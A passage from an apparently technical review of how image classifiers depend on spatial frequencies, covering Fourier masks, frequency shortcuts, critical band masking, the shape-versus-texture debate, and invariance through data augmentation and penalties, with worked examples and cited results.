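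The part of an image that is sufficient for a network's prediction may have little to do with the object in the picture. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) deleted pixels from CIFAR-10 images, which are small photographs in ten classes. They removed one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% remained. A ResNet-18 network classified these fragments with 94.76% accuracy, compared with 95.17% for complete images, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the fragments. Four people shown fragments of this size classified 19.2% correctly.

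Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels often lay outside the object, as when the network identified a traffic light from pixels in the sky.

The fragments also depended on which network and which search produced them. A second ResNet-18, trained the same way from different random starting weights, classified the first network's fragments with only 25.8% accuracy. For another network, ResNet-20, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images because of how the search broke ties. A different search algorithm found different fragments that were also sufficient. These results show, in real networks, the same kind of arbitrary choice as the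 one between a and b.

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments contain genuine statistical signals, because new networks trained only on fragments reached 94.96% accuracy on fragments of test images. But the original network's predicted class guided the choice of pixels in every image, including the test images, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal the class. Single-image Fourier masks have the same problem. Their results show that a network can classify unrecognisable textures, but not how it classifies a complete photograph.

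### What an unchanged loss leaves open

Karantzas and colleagues describe their mask as a symmetry in the cross-entropy loss and equate this with leaving the network's predictions unchanged. An unchanged loss guarantees an unchanged prediction when the correct class has a probability above one half, because no other class can have a higher probability. Below one half, the prediction can change, as in the earlier example where it went from cat to dog. In either case, a mask could delete whatever distinguishes two wrong classes from each other without changing the loss.

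A symmetry in the strict sense would also justify a stronger conclusion about each frequency. Rescalings of a component by positive factors form a group, and if the loss stayed the same under all of them, the component's strength would not matter at any value. A mask that deletes the component tests only the value zero, and because the deletion cannot be undone, it cannot belong to such a group. In the max(a, b) example, deleting b leaves the score at 3, but raising b to 5 raises the score to 5, so the network still responds to b even though it is invariant to b's deletion.

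Filtered images also differ from the training images, and this alone can cause errors. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Family Matters*, a study of how classifiers adapt to degraded images, point out that deleting frequencies alters every pixel, whereas covering part of a picture leaves the other pixels intact. Deleting a frequency sets its Fourier component to zero. Most components average close to zero over many photographs, because their phases vary and cancel out, but hardly any single photograph has an amplitude of exactly zero.

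One remedy is to train the model on such inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes doing this for text by adding to each training batch a copy of every input with most of its words removed at random. Models trained this way handle incomplete inputs much better, but retraining can also change the dependence that the experimenter wanted to measure. When Carter and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-18 with a random fifth of the pixels missing, the fragments it needed became larger and its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 75% to 80%.

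A more technical problem comes from how the Fourier transform stores waves. Almost every wave in an image occupies two entries in the grid of frequencies, at (u, v) and (−u, −v), and the filtered result is guaranteed to be a real image only if the mask treats both entries alike. Doloriel and colleagues therefore delete frequencies in pairs. If a mask multiplies one entry by m₁ and the other by m₂, and the program keeps only the real part of the result, the wave survives at this fraction of its strength:

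(m₁ + m₂)/2

If a mask has the entries 1 and 0 at a wave's pair of grid positions, both the mask and its complement halve the wave. The same wave would then appear in both filtered images, so comparing them would not show whether it was necessary. Karantzas and colleagues describe a mask with one adjustable entry per grid position and mention no rule for keeping paired entries equal. Paired entries that start equal receive the same updates and stay equal, but random starting values don't guarantee equal entries.

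### Networks whose frequencies can be read from the weights

Nobody knows in advance which frequencies a network uses for photographs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a task for which they could find the frequencies in the network's weights. They trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, much like hours on a clock. Here, a frequency is how many times a wave repeats over the numbers from 0 to 112.

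The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, for a few frequencies w. Its middle layers combine the coordinates for a and b using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer then gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies w. The cosines all reach their maximum when c is the correct sum and largely cancel for other answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the network relied on five frequencies, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers.

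They tested this explanation by deleting components. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly raised the loss, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the part of the middle layer's activity that carries the five frequencies to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

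The evidence is strong because the deletions confirmed, in both directions, an explanation the researchers had already worked out from the weights. But it does not validate masks on inputs, because Nanda and colleagues made their deletions inside the network and in its output, and the inputs were symbols with no frequencies to filter.

Redundancy can occur even in this simple task. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on the same additions. The network used six frequencies, which Rangamani deleted from the output layer, first individually and then cumulatively.

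| Frequency | Accuracy without this frequency | Accuracy without this and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The final figure is chance accuracy. Testing the frequencies one at a time would suggest that none of the six matters much, although the network cannot do the task without them. A sparse mask chosen to preserve accuracy could leave out frequencies 47 and 29 because the other four are enough for perfect accuracy, but the weights show that the network computes with both.

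### Checks on a mask

The most important check is to search for alternative masks. After finding one mask, the experimenter can delete its frequencies and search the rest, as *What made you do this?* does with other features. If a second mask preserves the loss, the first describes only one way the network can reach its answer. Repeating the original search is a weaker check because it can keep finding the same mask. Karantzas and colleagues found that their algorithm gave stable masks, but in the example with a = 3 and b = 2.9, every run that starts with both components at full strength will keep a.

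Once further searches find nothing, deleting the frequencies in all the masks together should bring the loss close to what it would be for an image without useful information. Deleting a random set with similar energy should do much less damage. Random sets are also a useful control when testing whether a set is sufficient. In Carter and colleagues' experiments, the ResNet-18 kept nearly all its accuracy on selected fragments of CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, when they kept a random 5% of the pixels instead.

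Replacing the deleted frequencies with those of other photographs would test whether their values matter, without introducing unnatural zeros. The comparison should cover the probabilities of all classes, on images not used to learn the mask. The search also needs to be tested on data where the answer is known, such as the artificial signals that Brüsch and colleagues used. A test of redundancy would use signals in which either of two separate frequency bands is enough to identify the label. The experimenter would first confirm that the trained network can classify the signals from either band alone, and then check whether the search finds both.

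## Other measurements of frequency dependence, and where they disagree

Learned masks are one of several ways to find out which frequencies a classifier depends on. Researchers also delete frequencies one at a time, test random sets of them, add noise to one band after another, or suppress visual cues such as texture that correspond only loosely to frequencies. Some of the results conflict. One kind of experiment suggests that standard image classifiers favour texture, while another suggests that they depend mostly on shape. In experiments with masks, adversarial training seems to make a network depend more on low frequencies, yet it also widens the range of frequencies in which noise causes errors.

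### Deleting frequencies one at a time

The simplest experiment deletes a band of frequencies from the test images and records how far accuracy falls. Abello, Hirata and Wang, in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, chose bands that each carried the same share of the images' total energy. On two datasets of very small images, deleting some of the higher bands reduced accuracy more than deleting the lowest. On larger photographs of animals and faces, the low bands generally mattered more. This pattern varied little between networks but depended heavily on how the effect of a deletion was scored. When Abello and colleagues divided the fall in accuracy by the resulting change in the pixels, middle and high frequencies mattered more than low ones on every dataset.

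In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for the frequencies a network uses to recognise each class. They deleted a single frequency from all images of one class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. After repeating this for every frequency, they selected the 5% whose deletion raised the loss most. They then filtered the test images of all classes to keep only those frequencies. On the filtered images, they measured the true positive rate (the share of images from the chosen class that the network still recognised) and the false positive rate (the share of images from other classes that it now assigned to the chosen class).

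If both rates are high, Wang and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a frequency shortcut, a small set of frequencies that is enough for it to assign the class, whatever else the image shows. They tested a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The network recognised 80% of the filtered zebra images and labelled 12% of the other filtered images as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. It also classified with high confidence a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

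Data augmentation weakened some shortcuts and created others. With one standard augmentation method, the true positive rate for zebras fell to 26%. After training on images with the textures of paintings, the network had a new shortcut for Siamese cats, with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 55%. The frequencies found for that network were also shortcuts for a vision transformer, despite its very different architecture. The transformer recognised 92% of the filtered container ships and gave the same label to 25% of the other images. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts come largely from the data.

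A high false positive rate could also arise because "container ship" is the network's default label for heavily filtered pictures. Keeping a random 5% of frequencies, or the 5% chosen for another class, would show whether the label depends on which frequencies are kept.

### Searching over sets of frequencies

Deleting one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that substitute for one another, as happened in Rangamani's recurrent network. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore searched over sets of frequencies instead.

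Their search first divides the grid of frequencies into large square patches. It draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the patches, and measures the network's loss on training images of each class when only the selected frequencies remain. The selections with the lowest loss for a class go on to the next stage, which divides them into smaller patches and again draws 60%. The ImageNet search has six stages, so the final set contains about 5% of all frequencies (0.6⁶). The table compares this search with the earlier method by the share of filtered test images that a ResNet18 recognised.

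| Class in ImageNet-10 | Frequencies from single deletions | Frequencies from the search over sets |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Ox | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Frog | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Trailer truck | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Container ship | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Siamese cat | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Zebra | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The airliner result is the clearest sign that the older method had missed sufficient sets of frequencies. The older method did better for zebras, so the random search can miss good sets too. Each figure is therefore a lower bound on what 5% of the frequencies can achieve. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 also found different sets for the airplane class, with similar stripes in different orientations.

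The two studies define a shortcut slightly differently. Wang and colleagues (2025) counted a class as having a shortcut if its true positive rate on filtered images exceeded a chosen threshold, without also requiring a high false positive rate. The true positive rate of 0.88 therefore shows that the frequencies are sufficient for the network to recognize most airliners, but not whether it would also classify filtered images of other classes, such as frogs, as airliners.

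### When shortcuts help and when they hurt

The new search was fast enough for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It took 220 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 for single deletions. With the strictest threshold, 0.9, only "window screen" counted as a shortcut class for ResNet18. The network recognised 94% of the filtered photographs of window screens but only 66% of the unfiltered ones, so something in the deleted frequencies must have led it to other answers. Wang and colleagues infer that the shortcut had kept the network from learning other features of the class. Alternatively, the filter may make many pictures look like a mesh, which could be checked by measuring the false positive rate.

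A network can have a strong shortcut and still use other information in the image. CCT, a compact transformer, had more shortcut classes than the other networks, but it recognised window screens better in complete images than in filtered ones. It had about the same accuracy as a ResNet50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs (80.6% against 80.1%) and did better on images with noise, blur or simulated bad weather (57.7% against 48.9%).

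Whether shortcuts help depends on whether the new images preserve the texture. Wang and colleagues found that the networks did better on shortcut classes than on other classes when tested on newly collected photographs, corrupted images, and a simple adversarial attack. The networks did worse on the shortcut classes in cartoons, paintings and toys, and about equally well on both groups in sketches. The advantage in the first three tests may be partly because the shortcut classes are easier, since the networks also did better on them in ordinary photographs. That would not explain why they did worse on those classes in cartoons and paintings.

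The 2023 study's test of harm was less convincing. Wang and colleagues paired zebras with horses, which have a similar shape but no stripes, and counted the network's answer as correct if it labelled a horse a zebra. The ResNet18 did so for only 3% of horses. They take this as evidence that the network had not learned the zebra's shape, but a network that recognised zebras well would also rarely label a horse a zebra.

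### Adding noise at one frequency

Deleting a frequency tests whether the network can work without it. Adding noise tests whether the network can ignore a disturbance there, which is closer to sensitivity, although the disturbances are often large. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced the Fourier heat map for this purpose. They add a single wave to an image x:

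x̃ = x ± vU

Here U is a wave of one frequency and direction, scaled to a total size of 1, v sets its strength, and the sign is random. They add this wave to many images, measure the network's error rate, repeat this for every wave, and plot the error rates on the grid of frequencies. A related method, which *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) attributes to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, measures how far an image can move along each frequency before the network's answer changes.

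On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training made many errors under perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training, and training on images with random pixel noise, made the network much more robust at the higher frequencies but slightly less robust at the very lowest. The lower robustness at low frequencies fits an earlier result that Yin and colleagues cite, in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85.7% to 55.3%. Contrast changes, like fog, act mostly on low frequencies.

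But robustness at particular frequencies did not always carry over to natural changes at those frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a normally trained network. Fog presumably combines its waves in a way that independent noise does not, and a heat map shows the effect of only one wave at a time.

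### Critical band masking

Psychologists have long used noise to find the spatial frequencies people use to recognise letters. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues applied this method, called critical band masking, to photographs and compared 14 people with 76 networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet images to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise of varying strength in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower limit. The people and the networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck.

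For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the strength of noise at which accuracy fell to 50%. Less noise at this point means greater sensitivity. They fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities across the seven bands and took its width at half its height:

width = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the curve in octaves. For people, the width was 1.00 octave, about what earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as two to four times as wide. The narrowest was 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, and the widest was 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies that people hardly notice can therefore make a network fail.

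The fixed threshold of 50% is a problem because some networks do badly on low-contrast images even before noise is added. A network that starts at 90% has to lose 44% of its correct answers to reach the threshold, but one that starts at 55% has to lose only 9%, so it will look more sensitive in every band. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the test with all 1,000 classes, which lowers accuracy further. With the fixed threshold, the fitted width for a standard ResNet-50 was a meaningless 11,295 octaves. When they first divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on noise-free images with the same low contrast, the width was 5.67 octaves.

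### The dispute over texture and shape

The claim that image classifiers favour texture comes mainly from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They selected pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 hybrid images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50's answers matched the texture in 77.9% of these cases and the shape in 22.1%. People's answers matched the shape in 95.9%.

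In the experiment described earlier, Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time. They shuffled the pieces of a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape. They also tried a three-by-three grid, which disturbs mainly the global shape, and it did less damage.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
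| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture, so the architecture alone does not cause the heavy dependence on local shape. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images tended to depend on colour.

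The shuffled images also test whether texture is sufficient, because each piece keeps its surface patterns. Texture was mostly not sufficient for the standard ResNet50. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted by design to patches of at most 33 by 33 pixels had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses for 86.4% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two results are compatible because the restricted network was trained under that restriction. Its accuracy shows that small patches contain enough information for much of the task, but an ordinary network may still have learned to use larger arrangements. The shuffled images also contain artificial edges between the pieces, which may cause some of the errors.

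### Preference and reliance

The two experiments measure different things, so the same network could produce both results. Suppose a network needs 2.5 units of evidence to recognise a class, and that in an ordinary photograph shape provides 3 units and texture provides 2. The network can still recognise the class if the texture is removed, but not if the shape is removed. Now suppose that a hybrid image has texture all over the background as well as on the object, so that texture provides 4 units. The network will classify this image by its texture, although it doesn't need texture to recognise the class in ordinary photographs.

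Burgert and colleagues point out that the hybrids do have texture in the background. They also object that the supposed textures include colour and parts of outlines, and that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues gave their own participants written class names instead.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the score itself. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score, 80%, as a network that recognises 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the hybrids, on average, and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the networks to the benchmark's preselected classes, the averages were 20% and 30%.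 The shape share calculated from these averages would be 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the size of the texture bias depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows.

People also found many of the hybrids hard to interpret. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about the textures was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues, who ran the study, built a replacement benchmark that presents shape and texture in separate images and uses classes that both people and networks can recognise. It scores each cue by how high the correct class ranks among all of a network's answers. These scores measure the network's sensitivity to each cue as well as its preference between them.

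Experiments that suppress cues also disagree with one another, so the difference between preference and reliance can't be the whole explanation. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture mildly and shape severely. The shuffling used to suppress shape may destroy more of the information that distinguishes the classes than the texture treatment does, in which case it would reduce any network's accuracy more.

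To put different treatments on one scale, Jiang and colleagues describe each image by the strength of its patterns at several scales and positions, using a fixed formula instead of a trained network. They then calculate J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within classes, before and after the treatment. The damage is

1 − J(after) / J(before)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. They compared blurring the image, which weakens texture, with warping it smoothly, which disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, so by this measure the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

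Matching the strength of the treatments is an improvement, but this result does not settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves small parts of an object largely intact, and this change may have contributed to the reversal. Their scale may also be unreliable, because they measured J(before) on the same 800 clean images they had used to find the directions that best separate the classes. With up to 512 numbers per image and so few images, some of the initial separation is probably accidental. Blurring and warping may destroy this accidental part to different degrees, in which case treatments that appear equally damaging on this scale would not be.

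The difference between preference and reliance can therefore explain why Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues reached opposite conclusions. But the two suppression experiments disagree about reliance itself, because of which treatments they used and how strong those treatments were. A standard network evidently uses both cues, and no experiment so far gives a ranking that holds for every reasonable way of removing them.

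### Whether these biases predict performance on new images

Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether biases of this kind predict how accurately a network classifies new images. They used 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. For each network, they measured the shape share on the hybrid images, the critical band, and the accuracy on images that kept only low or only high frequencies. They then compared these measures with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on corrupted and unusually difficult images, on renditions such as sketches, and under adversarial attack.

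No measure predicted all four. Networks that more often followed the shape were less accurate on ordinary photographs, contrary to the hope that resembling people would improve performance. Across all 48 networks, the ability to work from low frequencies correlated with adversarial robustness and little else. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies did better on everything except adversarial robustness, although even the best network recognised only about 9% of images from high frequencies alone. Networks with a narrower critical band were more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images but less robust to adversarial attacks.

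Subramanian and colleagues had found stronger links. Three properties of the critical band explained 51% of the variation in shape share among all their networks, and 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained ones. But their networks differed in architecture, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when the architecture was held fixed. Adversarially trained networks also often followed a different trend from the rest, so a correlation across all networks could reflect little more than the difference between the two groups. Even a reliable correlation would not show that changing a network's bias improves its performance, which only a training experiment can test.

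### Adversarial training and the width of the band

Karantzas and colleagues found that their masks shifted towards low frequencies after adversarial training, while Subramanian and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training widened the noise-sensitive band. Gavrikov and Keuper measured both tendencies in the same networks, so the conflict does not come from comparing different networks. In the table, the low-frequency score is a network's average accuracy on images that keep only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequency range, divided by its accuracy on complete images. The attack size is the largest total change that the training attacks could make to an image.

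| ResNet-50 training | Low-frequency score | Width of critical band | Shape share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 5.67 octaves | 21% |
| Adversarial, attack size 0.25 | 0.72 | 7.86 octaves | 34% |
| Adversarial, attack size 1 | 0.75 | 7.86 octaves | 48% |
| Adversarial, attack size 5 | 0.78 | 7.92 octaves | 69% |

The low-frequency score rose with adversarial training, even though the network recognised slightly fewer of the low-frequency images. Accuracy on complete images was 76.2% for the standard network and 56.1% for the one trained with the largest of these attacks. Multiplying these accuracies by the networks' low-frequency scores gives about 48% and 44% on the low-frequency images. The score rose because the adversarially trained network lost less accuracy when the high frequencies were removed.

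Most of the conflict disappears once we distinguish between sufficiency and sensitivity to noise. Suppose a network's score for a class is a + b, where a comes from low frequencies and b from high ones, and the only other class always scores 0. A typical photograph gives a = 3 and b = 0.1, because photographs contain little energy at high frequencies. Deleting b leaves a score of 3, so the network doesn't need the high frequencies and a sparse mask would drop them. But noise that lowers b by 4 brings the score to −0.9 and changes the answer. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering and noise give different results in people too.

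This distinction cannot reconcile critical bands with Fourier heat maps, since both use noise. In the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, adversarial training made a network more robust across most of the grid, whereas in the critical-band measurements it widened the band. Part of the disagreement may come from the frequency scale. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, three of the seven octave bands lie below 10 cycles per image, but together they cover only about 0.6% of the grid of frequencies. Losing robustness there would affect only a small spot at the centre of a heat map, but could widen the critical band by an octave or more. The heat maps for adversarial training also come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide and contain no horizontal or vertical wave finer than 16 cycles per image, so a high frequency in those images is a fairly low one in an ImageNet photograph.

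The noise levels in the critical band test may also exaggerate the band's width. Subramanian and colleagues used only four strengths of noise, so the measured sensitivity reaches its maximum once a network fails at the weakest one. In Gavrikov and Keuper's results, the fitted peak for the standard ResNet-50 and many of the other networks was at this maximum. If such a network becomes more sensitive overall, its curve can grow wider but not taller. Measuring heat maps and critical bands on the same ImageNet networks, with weaker noise and finer steps, would show how much of the widening is real.

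## Putting invariance into the training objective

Masks, noise and cue suppression show what a trained network depends on without changing it. Researchers can change what a network depends on by building a chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a shift, into the training objective. They do this with data augmentation, an invariance penalty, or a penalty on how fast the output changes as the transformation begins.

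### Three objectives

Data augmentation replaces the loss on an input x with the average loss over its transformed copies:

average over g of L(f(gx), y)

Here f is the network, L is the loss, and the label y is the same for every copy. If the transformations form a group, the average runs over the orbit of x. The full average often takes too much compute, so a training program usually draws one random g each time it uses an image and approximates the average over many steps. The formula never compares two outputs, so the network becomes more invariant only because all the copies have the same target.

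An invariance penalty makes the comparison directly:

L(f(x), y) + λD(f(x), f(gx))

D measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ sets its weight in the loss. The penalty can also compare activations in the network's inner layers. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, divided the average difference between copies of the same image by the average difference between all pairs of images in the batch. Without the division, a network could lower the penalty just by shrinking all its activations.

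The third objective dates from 1991, when Simard, Victorri, LeCun and Denker introduced tangent propagation. Let x(t) be the image x after a rotation by the angle t. The tangent vector v is the rate at which the pixels change at t = 0, and for a small angle

f(x(t)) ≈ f(x) + t·Df(x)v

where Df(x)v is the derivative of the output in the direction v. If small rotations should not affect the output, this derivative should be zero. Training therefore adds a penalty, which *A Geometric Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives in the form

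(λ/2)‖Df(x)v‖²

According to *Invariant backpropagation* (2015), Simard and colleagues described an image classifier trained this way to tolerate two kinds of translation, two kinds of scaling, and rotation. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each tangent vector must pass through a linearised copy of the network.

Tangent propagation also penalizes only the output's sensitivity to very small transformations. For the brightness detector described earlier, with its threshold of 10, the penalty would be zero at a brightness of 50, even though darkening the image to 5 changes the answer. Augmentation and invariance penalties can include large transformations and those, such as mirroring, that have no intermediate steps.

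### A worked example

Suppose a model has two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a squared loss, and the transformation flips the sign of x₂. In the four-sample rows used earlier, x₁ could be the average brightness and x₂ the strength of the fast wave, because shifting a row by one sample preserves the average and flips the sign of the fast wave.

Augmentation averages the loss over the original and the flipped input:

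½[(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)² + (w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − y)²] = (w₁x₁ − y)² + w₂²x₂²

Expanding the two squares gives cross terms of 2w₂x₂(w₁x₁ − y) with opposite signs, which cancel. Those terms were the only way x₂ could help predict y. w₂ now appears only in a penalty, so its best value is zero and the model stops using x₂.

The other two objectives produce a similar term. The squared difference between the outputs for the original and flipped inputs is 4w₂²x₂². A flip has no tangent vector, but gradually rescaling x₂ gives the tangent vector (0, x₂) and a penalty of (λ/2)w₂²x₂². However, both penalties are added to the original loss, so its cross term remains.

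Whether this matters depends on what x₂ contributes. Suppose x₁, x₂ and y are always equal. Ordinary training can then end at any weights that add up to 1, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½). Training with augmentation gives (1, 0), and so does training with an invariance penalty for any positive λ. The model becomes invariant without losing accuracy, because x₂ was redundant.

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ take the values 1 and −1 in all four combinations and that y = x₁ + ½x₂. Then x₂ carries information about y that x₁ lacks.

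| Training objective | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Augmentation | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The penalty only reduces the model's use of x₂, while augmentation eliminates it. Augmentation also puts contradictory labels into the data. The input (1, 1) appears once with its own label, 1.5, and once as the flipped copy of (1, −1), with the label 0.5. The best prediction for both copies is 1, the average of the two labels.

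### What the group theory of augmentation shows

Chen, Dobriban and Lee analysed augmentation as averaging over the orbits of a group. They showed that if every transformed input is as likely to occur as the original and has the same label, averaging the loss over orbits leaves its expected value unchanged but reduces its variance. The averaging removes the variance within orbits and leaves only the variance between them. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates this result.

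Suppose there are only four equally likely images, in two orbits of two, and a network's losses are 1 and 3 in one orbit and 5 and 7 in the other. The mean is 4 and the variance is 5. Replacing each loss by the average of its orbit gives 2, 2, 6 and 6, which have the same mean but a variance of 4. A training set is a random sample, so lower variance makes its average loss a more reliable estimate of the loss on new data.

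The result depends on the labels and frequencies of the images being symmetric. In the table above they were not, and averaging changed the problem the model was solving. Chen and colleagues' framework allows for approximate symmetry, where augmentation reduces variance but adds some bias.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, study this trade-off through the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new data and on its training data. They prove an upper limit on the gap with three terms. The first grows as the augmented data become less like the original data, the second as the trained network depends more on particular training examples, and the third as the network becomes more sensitive to the choice of augmentations. All three are related to the greatest distance a transformation can move an input. Mild transformations keep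 the data realistic but do little to prevent overfitting. Making them stronger reduces the dependence on individual examples but increases the other two terms.

In experiments on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the limit followed the measured gap. But distance is only a rough guide to harm. A mirror image can differ from the original at almost every pixel and still show the same object, and a small change can turn one letter into another.

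Chen and colleagues' framework also covers the symmetry of the averaged loss in the weights. Take a one-layer model, f(x) = σ(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results, and σ is any function of that sum. Rotating an image by a quarter turn has the same effect on the sum as rotating the grid of weights the opposite way. If h is a rotation in the group, then

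⟨hw, gx⟩ = ⟨w, h⁻¹gx⟩

As g runs through all the rotations, h⁻¹g runs through them too, in a different order, so the average loss is the same for the weights hw as for w. This is why the averaged loss in the sign-flip example contains w₂² and does not change when w₂ becomes −w₂.

### Shifts and low frequencies

Karantzas and colleagues used this symmetry to argue that training on shifted images should make a network favour low frequencies. Let q(u) be the loss on one image when the weights of a one-layer, one-dimensional model are shifted by a distance u. Shifting the image has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so training on all shifts from −a to a replaces q with a running average:

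(1/2a) ∫ q(u − t) dt, with t from −a to a

A running average smooths a curve. If q contains a wave cos(2πγu), where γ is the number of cycles per unit of distance, averaging leaves the same wave multiplied by

sin(2πγa) / (2πγa)

This is the sinc factor. It depends only on γa, the number of cycles that fit into the largest shift.

| Cycles in the largest shift | Sinc factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
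| 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.21 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 |

A negative factor flips the wave upside down without removing it. If the shifts have no limit, only the constant part of the loss remains. The rest of the argument is that gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so a loss with weaker high frequencies should produce weights with weaker high frequencies. Such weights would respond mainly to low frequencies in the image.

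The sinc factor is correct, but inferring the weights from the loss is imprecise even for a one-layer model. Suppose a linear model has to output 1 for an image of a single wave, and its response to the image shifted by t is A·cos(2πγt). Without augmentation, the best A is 1. If the shifts extend to a quarter of a cycle each way, the average cosine is 0.64 and the average squared cosine is 0.5, so squared loss is lowest when A = 0.64/0.5 ≈ 1.27. Augmentation has increased the weight on the wave, even though the sinc factor is below 1. The best weight falls to zero only when the shifts reach half a cycle each way.

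The sinc factor would also predict little contrast between low and high frequencies in Karantzas and colleagues' own experiment, where they shifted images by up to 0.4 of their width. The factor is already down to 0.23 for a wave that completes one cycle across the image, and it is smaller for finer waves.

In a deeper network, the conclusion can fail completely. A network with more than one layer can compute a wave's amplitude, which shifts leave unchanged. One unit responds to the wave with A·cos(2πγt), a second unit, whose weights are a quarter of a cycle further along, responds with A·sin(2πγt), and the next layer squares and adds the two responses:

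A²cos²(2πγt) + A²sin²(2πγt) = A²

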